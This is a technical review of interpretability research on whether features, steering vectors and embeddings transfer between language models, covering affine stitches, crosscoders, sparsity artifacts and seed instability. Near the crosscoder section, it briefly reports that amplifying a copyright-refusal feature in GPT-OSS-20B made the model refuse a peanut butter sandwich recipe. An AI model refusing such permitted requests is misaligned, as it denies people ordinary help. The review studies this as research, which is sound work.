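Chen and colleagues looked at which features of GPT-2 small keep their role when their affine stitch maps them into GPT-2 medium. To sort the features into two types, they first had another language model rewrite sentences from a large body of text five times each, keeping the grammar, punctuation and function words but replacing the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". Features active on all versions counted as structural, and the rest as semantic. One structural feature responds to nouns after "the", and one semantic feature responds to geometric concepts.

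A feature's transfer score is the correlation between two products, one for the original feature in the small model and one for the transferred feature in the large model. Each product is the feature's activation on a token multiplied by the weight that the feature's direction gives to the next token. Structural features transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly, so they accounted for most of the highest and lowest scores. The Pythia and Gemma pairs showed a similar pattern.

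Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings, while the structural core stays the same. This experiment provides little evidence for or against that, because all its features come from the small model's autoencoder, which excludes any feature that only the large model has. The large model might have replaced some of the small model's broad features with narrower ones, but the experiment didn't test for this.

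How often features are active, rather than what they mean, could explain much of the result. Structural features are active more often, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training the stitch to minimize squared error therefore favors preserving them. Rarity might also produce the split among semantic features. If a feature is active on five tokens out of many thousands, nearly every point in the correlation is zero in both models, so the score will be close to 1 if the few active tokens coincide and close to 0 if they don't, with little in between. Comparing structural and semantic features that are active equally often would separate the effect of meaning from that of frequency.

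The sorting of features into structural and semantic is also rough. A feature that responds only to the word "But" counts as structural because the rewrites keep that word, while a feature that responds to words ending in "-bility" counts as semantic. A correlation doesn't show that the transferred feature has the same effect on the large model's behaviour.

### Steering towards a language

Behaviour can be tested by steering. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues computed the difference between a Gemma model's average activation on text in that language and on English text, using translated proceedings of the European Parliament. They used this vector to push the model towards the language on 163 prompts that didn't ask for it, and counted the responses that came out in the right language. The table gives the percentage for vectors computed in the model itself and for vectors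 carried over from the other model:

| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Estonian | 36 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Latvian | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

For each language, Chen and colleagues divide the success of the transferred vector by that of the model's own vector, with a maximum of 1. They find higher ratios for languages that appear more often in OpenWebText, the web text they used to fit the stitch.

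The ratio is misleading when the model's own vector barely works. French counts as a perfect transfer into the 9B model because that model's own French vector succeeded only 9% of the time. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese have the same problem. Latvian counts as a complete failure, although the 9B model's own Latvian vector didn't work either. The ratios for the 2B model are a fairer measure, since its own vectors worked to some extent for all 20 languages. In that model, the transferred vectors for German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese kept more than 80% of the effect, while those for eleven languages kept less than 30%.

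The overall correlation doesn't by itself show that languages transfer poorly because they are rare in the web text, since the frequent languages are also mostly close relatives of English or of one another, and Gemma probably learned them better. Czech is more informative. Each model's own vector makes it answer in Czech about half the time, so both models represent the language in a way that steering can use, but vectors transferred in either direction almost never work. The same is true of Bulgarian, Estonian, Slovak and Slovenian, though their own vectors are mostly weaker. These failures are hard to explain by saying that one model doesn't represent the language. A more likely cause is that the stitch was fitted on mostly English text, so it had little data on the directions that distinguish these languages. Adding Czech text and fitting the stitch again would test this.

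The relevant measure is how rare something is in the text used for fitting. When Chen and colleagues steered chat models to follow formatting instructions, transfer from small to large models was generally weak. They suspect the stitch had never been fitted on the special markers that divide a chat into turns. Those markers occur in every conversation with a chat model but not in ordinary web text.

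### Disease names in patient records

Jha and colleagues are more optimistic about unfamiliar concepts. They trained vec2vec on passages from Natural Questions, used it to translate the embeddings of patient records, and then tried to infer the patients' diseases. The target model embedded 2,673 disease descriptions, very few of which occur in the training passages. An inference counted as correct if at least one of the ten descriptions nearest to the translated record applied to the patient. They argue that preserving the meaning of terms like "alveolar periostitis", a dental condition absent from the training data, is evidence for a universal representation.

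The scores are much less encouraging. The table averages them separately for pairs of encoders built on different language models and for pairs built on the same one, with the range in brackets:

| Encoders | Translated record | Untranslated record | Record and diseases in one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different backbones (14 pairs) | 0.20 (0.09–0.36) | 0.09 (0.03–0.20) | 0.76–1.00 |
| Same backbone (6 pairs) | 0.53 (0.36–0.90) | 0.66 (0.40–0.98) | 0.96–1.00 |

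For encoders with different backbones, the untranslated vectors are in unrelated coordinates, so their scores are close to chance. Ten randomly chosen candidates would include any given correct disease 0.4% of the time, but a record can have many labels, so the chance of at least one match is higher. Translation roughly doubles the chance score on average, so it preserves some medical content. In about four out of five records, however, the ten candidates still include none of the correct diseases. For encoders with the same backbone, translation makes the result worse in all six cases.

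The success criterion also favors common conditions. A translated record that is close to one frequent diagnosis counts as correct even if it has lost every rare diagnosis. A result for one unseen term doesn't show how well translation works for unseen terms in general. Measuring that would require scoring each disease separately and grouping the scores by how often the disease occurs in the training passages.

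As with the retrieval of whole records, most of this failure occurs in translating content that both encoders already represent. Without translation, each encoder connects records to the right diseases at least 76% of the time. "Unseen" here means unseen by the translator, since the encoders had learned from far more text than the passages used to fit vec2vec.

### Rare words in bilingual dictionaries

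Researchers who translated word embeddings between languages encountered the problem years earlier. In *Don't Forget the Long Tail!*, Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2019) noticed that the standard test dictionaries drew mostly on the 10,000 most frequent words in each language. They built 40 dictionaries for related Slavic and Romance languages, covering most of each word's inflected forms, and tested three methods that learn a rotation from known word pairs. From Catalan to Portuguese, the best method correctly translated 83% of the 10,000 most frequent words but only 40% of those ranked between 200,000 and 300,000. They had fitted the rotation on the 200,000 most frequent words in each language, which included none of the rarer group.

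Czarnowska and colleagues then separated two difficulties by giving the method only the forms of the correct target word and asking it to pick the right one. This removes the problem of finding the word and leaves only the fine distinction between its forms:

| Languages | Whole vocabulary (%) | Forms of the correct word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Polish → Czech | 42.0 | 80.6 |
| French → Spanish | 47.8 | 78.0 |
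| Catalan → Portuguese | 62.8 | 83.1 |

The method's accuracy depended more on how common the grammatical form was than on how common the word was. For some frequent adjective endings in Polish, it always picked the right Czech form, even for uncommon words. It did badly on rare verb forms, even when the verb was common. We would expect this if directions overlap. Thousands of frequent words share a common ending, so the translator can learn the ending's direction from them and apply it to words missing from its training data. A rare ending appears in few words, which leaves the translator little data for learning its direction.

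Some low scores come from ambiguity rather than rarity. Only 1.5% of French plural imperatives received the right Spanish translation, compared with 56.7% of singular nouns. French generally uses the same form for a command and for the present tense, as in "parlez", while Spanish has two forms, "hablad" and "habláis". The French embedding has a single vector for both uses, so no translator can determine from that vector which Spanish form is the correct answer in the test.

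Rare words may also have poor vectors before anyone translates them. *SMI* (2026), a paper on representing medical concepts, treats a concept's embedding as the average of n independent noisy samples, so its expected squared error shrinks as 1/n. If that error is 1 for a single sample, even a perfect rotation between two such embeddings leaves an expected squared distance of 2/n, because both vectors contain errors. The typical distance from the target is about 0.04 for a word seen a thousand times in each language and 0.45 for one seen ten times. Real models also learn about a rare word from related ones, so the true decline may be less steep. Comparing two embeddings of the same language, trained on separate samples of text, would show how much of the decline on rare words comes from noise in the vectors rather than translation.

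### Whether rare features differ more between models

Studies of sparse autoencoders have produced conflicting results about rare features. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the features found by a new kind of autoencoder with those found by a standard one. The new autoencoder's features that had no match in the standard one were active on a median of 0.8% to 1.0% of tokens, while shared features were active on 2.5% or more. But a control matched for frequency accounted for a substantial part of the apparent novelty, so a feature may seem new only because rare features are harder to match.

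By contrast, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found that rare features were more likely than frequent ones to survive pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. They trained one autoencoder on the original language model and another on the pruned copy, then looked for pairs of features with similar directions. After they removed the smallest 30% of the weights from Gemma 3 1B, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features still had a counterpart, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. The pattern held in two other models and with a second pruning method. They suggest that rare features depend on fewer shared weights, so pruning is less likely to damage them.

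The higher survival rate of rare features after pruning is weak evidence about translation, because a pruned copy inherits its features, while a separately trained model has to learn them. The autoencoders' training may also have produced the pattern. Two autoencoders with different random seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features even on the same model, while the original and pruned models often shared more than half. That is strange unless the autoencoders compared across models started from the same seed. If they did, rare features would match partly because training adjusts a feature mainly on the tokens where it is active, so a rare one stays close to its starting direction in both autoencoders. Borobia and colleagues also found that the features that survived pruning had no more effect on the model's output than those that didn't. Repeating the comparison with different autoencoder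 seeds for the two models would show how much of the rare features' advantage remains.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to fit the translator on more examples of the rare concept. If the feature from the first example appeared on 1% of the fitting tokens instead of 0.001%, its variance would rise from 0.001 to about 1, and the same ridge penalty would leave 99% of its weight. Roughly 20 image-caption pairs made Gideoni and colleagues' models much better at detecting toothbrushes, which suggests that a few examples can help a lot. But someone has to know in advance which concepts matter. Giving existing examples more weight is easier, but it adds no new information and gives their noise the same extra weight.

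Czarnowska and colleagues let their method pair two words during training only if both had the same grammatical form. Accuracy rose modestly for French to Spanish (from 47.8% to 50.2%) and Catalan to Portuguese (from 62.8% to 64.2%), but fell for Ukrainian to Russian (from 68.4% to 61.1%). The rule restricted training to words with known grammatical labels, so the loss of data may have offset the gain from better pairs.

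Another approach is to compare features instead of raw activations, since features can be weighted by rarity. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) does this to match items such as mathematical statements and the terms of two ontologies. Without weighting, every task relied on the same few features. Weighting rare features more heavily raised the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the correct item's rank) by 0.11 to 0.66 in all 78 runs. For ontology and knowledge-graph terms, between 87% and 94% of the similarity between correct matches came from features active on less than 0.1% of ordinary text. Rare features therefore carry much of what identifies a concept. But each comparison used features from a single model, so the results don't show that rare features can be translated into another model.

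*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trains a single dictionary of features for four language models of about a billion parameters from different families. Each model has its own encoder into the dictionary and its own decoder out of it. During about half of training, the four encoders jointly determine which features are active in a piece of text, with their activations scaled so that no model dominates. The rest of the time, the encoder of one randomly picked model determines them alone. Each decoder learns to rebuild its own model's activation from those features, using its own encoder's values for them and also the other encoders' values. Translation consists of encoding with one model and decoding with another. This explained 75% of the target's variance on average and did better than the strongest affine stitch on all twelve ordered pairs of models.

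That is an improvement in average quality, which again mostly reflects common features. Autoencoders trained separately for each model explained 83.1% of the variance, and the shared dictionary explained 80.3% when each model used it alone. The difference of 2.8 points is small, but it could come from losing 2,800 features like the one in the first example. Ognev and colleagues also report that the median correlation between a feature's activations across models is 1.8 times as high with the shared dictionary as with separately trained autoencoders matched afterwards. This is better evidence because a median counts rare and common features equally, but it would stay high even if the rarest third of the features transferred badly.

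Better tests would at least reveal the losses. A larger gallery tests fine distinctions better because it contains closer alternatives. A test covers rare concepts only if they appear in both the gallery and the items being translated. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore searched the whole target vocabulary, rather than the usual 200,000 most frequent words, and reported accuracy for each frequency band.

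None of these changes to the fitting can help if the receiver never learned the concept. A probe trained on plenty of examples of the receiver's own activations can check for this. If the probe works on those activations but fails on translated ones, and adding examples of the concept to the fitting data closes the gap, the problem was in the fitting. If the probe fails even on the receiver's own activations, the concept may be missing or may be present in a form the probe can't read.

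## When a failed translation shows that a representation is unique to one model

Suppose a translator between two language models works on most text but fails on one feature of model A, a direction that becomes active when a user asks for something harmful. The failure supports the conclusion that model B lacks this feature only if the translation is from B to A, because a translator from A to B can discard whatever B doesn't represent.

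Calling a representation unique to model A can mean that model B lacks the information, that B has the information but no single direction for it, or that B has the direction but uses it in other situations. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found a feature in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B that controls how closely its answers follow the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. They found no linear counterpart in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They limit their claim to the matching direction and note that Llama may still have full information about the party's positions.

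### Tests for the other explanations

Before anyone concludes that a feature is unique to A, there are at least five other explanations to exclude:

| Other explanation | Test | Result that leaves uniqueness standing |
|---|---|---|
| The translator is too weak | Fit a more flexible one, such as a small nonlinear network | It also fails on held-out inputs |
| The fitting data hardly contain the concept | Add examples of it and refit | Accuracy doesn't improve |
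| The experimenter joined the wrong layers | Try every layer of B, or several at once | No layer works |
| B encodes the concept nonlinearly | Train linear and nonlinear probes on B's activations | Both kinds fail |
| Separate training runs differ anyway | Translate into A from a second copy of A, trained from another seed | The copy predicts the feature much better than B does |

Probes are especially useful because they bypass the translator, but a very flexible probe needs the same kind of control as a flexible translator, such as a run on an untrained network. Some of the most striking translation failures wouldn't count as evidence that a representation is unique to one model. The separate models that Gideoni and colleagues connected already had representations of the objects left out of the paired data, and both Gemma models could answer in Czech even though Czech steering vectors didn't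 transfer.

A second copy of A, trained separately, provides a ceiling for how well B can be expected to predict A's features. Suppose B's activations predict 40% of the variance in the harmful-request feature and the second copy's predict 45%. B then lacks very little of what separately trained networks normally have in common, even though it leaves 60% of the variance unpredicted. By contrast, Koepke and colleagues found fine structure that was consistent within each modality but unmatched across them, which can't be ordinary variation between separately trained networks.

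An experimenter can also test whether the untranslated part affects A's behavior. Let a be A's activation and T(b) the best prediction of it from B's. The experimenter replaces a with T(b), which removes the remainder a − T(b), and runs A's later layers. If A answers as before, the remainder may be only noise. If A stops refusing harmful requests but otherwise behaves normally, the remainder contains something that A uses. As a control, the experimenter removes a random vector of the same size to see how much damage any error of that size would do. This intervention can't show that B lacks the concept, so the probe is still needed.

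### How a crosscoder sorts features

Running these tests on thousands of features would be slow, and an experimenter has to think of a concept before probing for it. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a tool that searches for unique features directly. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once (or on several layers). For an input x with activations a in model A and b in model B, it computes one list of feature activations from both:

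f = ReLU(W_A a + W_B b + constant),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each feature i has two directions, pᵢ for rebuilding A's activation and qᵢ for rebuilding B's:

a′ = Σᵢ fᵢ pᵢ + constant and b′ = Σᵢ fᵢ qᵢ + constant.

Training minimises

‖a − a′‖² + ‖b − b′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ( ‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖ ),

averaged over inputs. The last term, the sparsity penalty, keeps most features at zero on any one input.

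If a feature helps to rebuild only A's activations, its direction q should shrink to nothing. The lengths of p and q therefore indicate which model a feature belongs to. One common version of the comparison is

Δ = ½ ( 1 + (‖p‖ − ‖q‖) / max(‖p‖, ‖q‖) ).

Equal lengths give 0.5. Lengths of 2 and 0.1 give 0.975, and lengths of 2 and 0 give 1. A feature typically counts as shared if its value is between 0.4 and 0.6, as specific to A if it is above 0.9, and as specific to B if it is below 0.1.

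Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each model and nearly all the others shared. A shared feature has one direction in each model, and the two were usually closely aligned, though for a few thousand features their correlation was very low or negative. Most of the model-specific features were hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that model-specific features tend to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings.

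### How the sparsity penalty makes shared features look specific

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the three clear groups depend heavily on the penalty. They identified two ways the penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model.

Shrinkage can make a shared feature look unique to one model. Suppose a feature, when active, contributes a vector of length 3 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.4 to the base model's. The crosscoder rebuilds a contribution of length c with a vector whose length v minimises (c − v)² + λv. This length is c − λ/2, or 0 if c − λ/2 is negative. With λ = 1, the crosscoder rebuilds 2.5 of the chat model's 3 and none of the base model's 0.4, so the feature gets a Δ of 1 although both models have it.

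The other is splitting. Suppose that a shared feature has an activation of 2 and directions of length 1 in both models, so its penalty (leaving out λ) is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The crosscoder could instead use two features, one with only a chat direction and the other with only a base direction. If both were active on the same inputs, they would give the same reconstruction and the same total penalty, 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, so the objective would be equal either way. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of supposedly model-specific features, one from each model, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts, so both models may have the same direction but use it differently.

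To detect both faults, they looked for each chat-only feature in the base model's activations. For each model, they found the number β that makes β fᵢ pᵢ fit the activations best, then divided the base model's β by the chat model's. If the concept is present at full strength in the chat model whenever the feature is active, but in the base model only half the time and at 0.8 of the strength, the ratio is 0.4. A ratio near 0 supports the label "chat-only", and a ratio near 1 means that the base model has the feature too. Repeating the calculation on the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the part that other features rebuilt reveals splitting.

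A BatchTopK crosscoder avoids this problem by not penalising lengths. Instead, it keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch, with a fixed average number per input. Keeping a small base direction then adds no penalty, and splitting a shared feature uses two of the allowed activations instead of one. In the table, which compares the two kinds of crosscoder, "false" features are those with a ratio above 0.6.

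| Original model → further-trained model | Length penalty: specific | Of these, false | BatchTopK: specific | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B → chat version | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → chat version | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B → chat version | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat → medical version | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B → further reasoning training | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

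Each of the Gemma crosscoders in the first row had 73,728 features, so the share specific to the chat model fell from 4.3% to 0.2%. These counts depend on the cut-off. When features are judged by the ratios instead of the lengths, the BatchTopK crosscoder found more specific features than the other crosscoder, with 301 ratios below 0.2 compared with 13, and 2,035 below 0.6 compared with 982. So the remedy removed false positives from the length comparison, but that comparison now misses many features mostly specific to the chat model.

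Looking for a chat model's direction in the base model makes sense only because the chat model was trained from the base model and the two still share coordinates. If the base model represented the same concept along an entirely different direction, the ratio would be low and the feature would still count as specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues also note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations.

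### Whether the specific features affect behaviour

Minder and colleagues then ran a version of the intervention test. They took the base model's activation, added the chat model's contributions from a chosen set of features, and passed the result to the chat model's later layers. They used KL divergence to measure how much closer this brought the next-token predictions to the chat model's own.

The 3,176 most chat-specific features of the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma were ranked by Δ and split into halves. Near the start of a response, where the two models differ most, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between them, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. In the crosscoder with the length penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half. The genuine features include several that activate when the chat model is about to refuse, and one that activates on false statements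 by the user. About 40% of the 134 chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that divide a chat into turns.

But the crosscoder left out much of the difference between the models. Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap near the start of responses and 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. So a crosscoder that finds no features specific to one model, as in the last two rows of the table, is weak evidence that the models are the same.

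### Models with different designs

Features unique to one model should be more common when the models never shared any training. But crosscoder training favours shared features because they reduce the reconstruction error in both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is favoured over one that reduces it by 1.0 in only one. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard BatchTopK crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, no feature came close to being exclusive to one model. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had directions only about eight times as long in Llama as in Qwen.

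They therefore divided the dictionary in advance into features exclusive to Llama, features exclusive to Qwen and shared features. An exclusive feature has no direction in the other model, so training never pushes it to become shared. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. The divided crosscoder recovered more of these 102 than a standard one, but it usually also put more shared concepts in the exclusive parts.

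The experimenter fixes the size of each part, so the number of exclusive features is an assumption. With 5% of the 131,072 features reserved, the exclusive parts will hold thousands of features however similar the models are. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of these features don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method only for finding candidates to test.

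Their main test treats a failed translation as evidence that a feature is unique to one model. They fitted a linear map between the two models, translated a feature's direction, and steered each model with its own version. Another language model rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. The features in the divided crosscoder's exclusive parts scored higher than the most one-sided features of the standard crosscoder. The feature for Communist Party positions scored the maximum of 5, as did one in Llama for American exceptionalism. On 30 prompts, each feature strongly changed its own model's answers and had almost no effect on the other model's.

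These results show that the models differ in how they can be steered, but the exclusivity score can't rule out that the linear map is poor, which is a real risk with rare political features. A more direct check would compute a steering vector for the same political positions from Llama's own activations. If that vector worked, Llama would have a usable direction that the linear map had missed.

The results partly held up under repeated training. Across five runs that varied the seed and the size of the exclusive parts, the broad feature for party positions appeared every time. The feature for American exceptionalism appeared in four runs, and narrower ones, such as a feature for the sovereignty of Taiwan, appeared in two or three. A comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B also found a similar feature for party positions, but this replication is weaker than it looks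 because the DeepSeek model builds on a Qwen3 model. The same comparison unexpectedly found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Increasing it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter sandwich.

### Features that translate but don't match

Some methods look for what models have in common and set the rest aside. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that converts activations from different models into a single set of concepts, then uses a separate decoder for each model to rebuild its activations. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) extracts concepts from each vision model separately, then checks whether they vary together across the same images. With either method, one might conclude that a concept with no match in the other models is unique to its own.

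Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, show why translation can succeed even when a feature has no counterpart in the other model. They distinguish translation from concept consistency. Let E_A and E_B convert the models' activations, a and b, into features, and let D_B convert features back into B's activations. Translation requires D_B(E_A(a)) = b, so that A's features rebuild B's activation. Concept consistency requires E_A(a) = E_B(b), so that the same features are active to the same degree in both models.

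If the decoder never gives two sets of features the same activation, and each autoencoder rebuilds its own model perfectly, the two properties are equivalent. But a sparse autoencoder has more features than dimensions, so different sets of features can give the same activation. Suppose a two-dimensional space has features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An autoencoder can describe the point (1, 1) with the first two features or with the third alone. If one model's autoencoder uses the first two and the other model's uses the third, the third feature looks unique to one model, although both models contain the same vector.

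Dhimoila and colleagues tested several training methods on three vision models. They scored translation by how well activations and the effects of interventions carried over, and scored consistency by whether tests built on one model's features also worked on another's:

| Method | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Trained for translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
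| Trained for consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Trained for both | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| Crosscoder, features computed from all the models | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, features computed from one model | 0.319 | 0.000 |

Separate autoencoders score zero because their features are in unrelated orders, so the zero isn't evidence that the models differ. The rows for training on one property are more informative. Most features stayed unmatched even when translation was good, and translation barely worked when features were reasonably well matched. Autoencoders trained to send activations to the other model's space and back scored only 0.072 for translation and 0.000 for consistency, so a successful round trip didn't imply good translation or consistent features.

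The crosscoder's collapse in the last row points to the opposite mistake, treating a unique feature as shared. Suppose only A has a feature for zebras. The crosscoder can read it from A's activations and use it to rebuild B's typical response to a zebra, which may be a mixture of horse and stripes. The feature then has a substantial direction in both models and counts as shared, even though B's activations alone may not suffice to compute it. Checking whether each model's activations can activate the feature on their own would expose such cases.

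High scores correspond to similarities that people can see. Dhimoila and colleagues showed people the images that most activated a feature in one model and asked them which of two other sets of images belonged to its partner. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for well-aligned features as for poorly aligned ones, and 2.75 times as high as for features trained without any alignment.

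### Different features from the same model

Autoencoders can learn different features even when they are trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random seed. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. The same problem occurred in three language models, at several layers and with several kinds of autoencoder.

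Two autoencoders trained on the same model share only 30% of their features, even though translation between a model and itself is trivially perfect. Claims of uniqueness have to be compared with this baseline. If autoencoders trained on two different models share 24% of their features, it would be wrong to call the other 76% unique, because 70% would have no partner even if the models were identical. Differences between the models can account for only the remaining six percentage points. The baseline has to come from the same kind of autoencoder on the same layer, because the overlap varies and was far lower in the pruning experiments by Borobia and colleagues.

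A crosscoder avoids part of this problem because both models share a single dictionary, which leaves no separate lists to match. But the features in that dictionary still depend on the seed, as those for Taiwan and American exceptionalism show. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with a length penalty were more stable across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of features, even at the same sparsity. BatchTopK is of the second kind, so it may remove false differences between the models while making the list of features less repeatable. A feature that recurs across several seeds is therefore much better evidence than one from a single run.

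### The hope for a single set of concepts

If capable models converge, we might be able to compile one list of concepts from many models and use it to interpret each model's activations. Dhimoila and colleagues base their framework on a similar assumption, that independently trained models recover the same sparse set of concepts. They compare methods for finding such a set but don't test whether it exists. They acknowledge that the framework doesn't explicitly model features unique to one model. In a test with artificial data, though, training for translation recovered the shared factors without erasing those unique to one model.

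The seed results are a problem for this hope even where translation works perfectly. They have at least two possible interpretations. One is that Llama has about 440,000 real features and each autoencoder found a random 131,000 of them, so two autoencoders would share about 30%. In that case, a complete list might exist, and larger dictionaries or many combined runs should gradually fill it in. Another is that the activations have many equally good descriptions, like the point (1, 1), and no list is the correct one. Paulo and Belrose lean towards the second interpretation, describing an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a universal list of what the model uses.

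On either interpretation, successful translation between models is better evidence that they share a space than that they share a list of concepts, because a rotation can match every point in two spaces without identifying any directions in them as the real concepts.

A common list might also have to get longer as models get larger. Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size and grouped the layers by shared features. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another, but the smallest model's middle layers were grouped separately from those of the two larger models. They suggest that new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models grow. They hadn't yet examined the features behind the split, so the larger models may have new concepts there or may only arrange the old ones differently.
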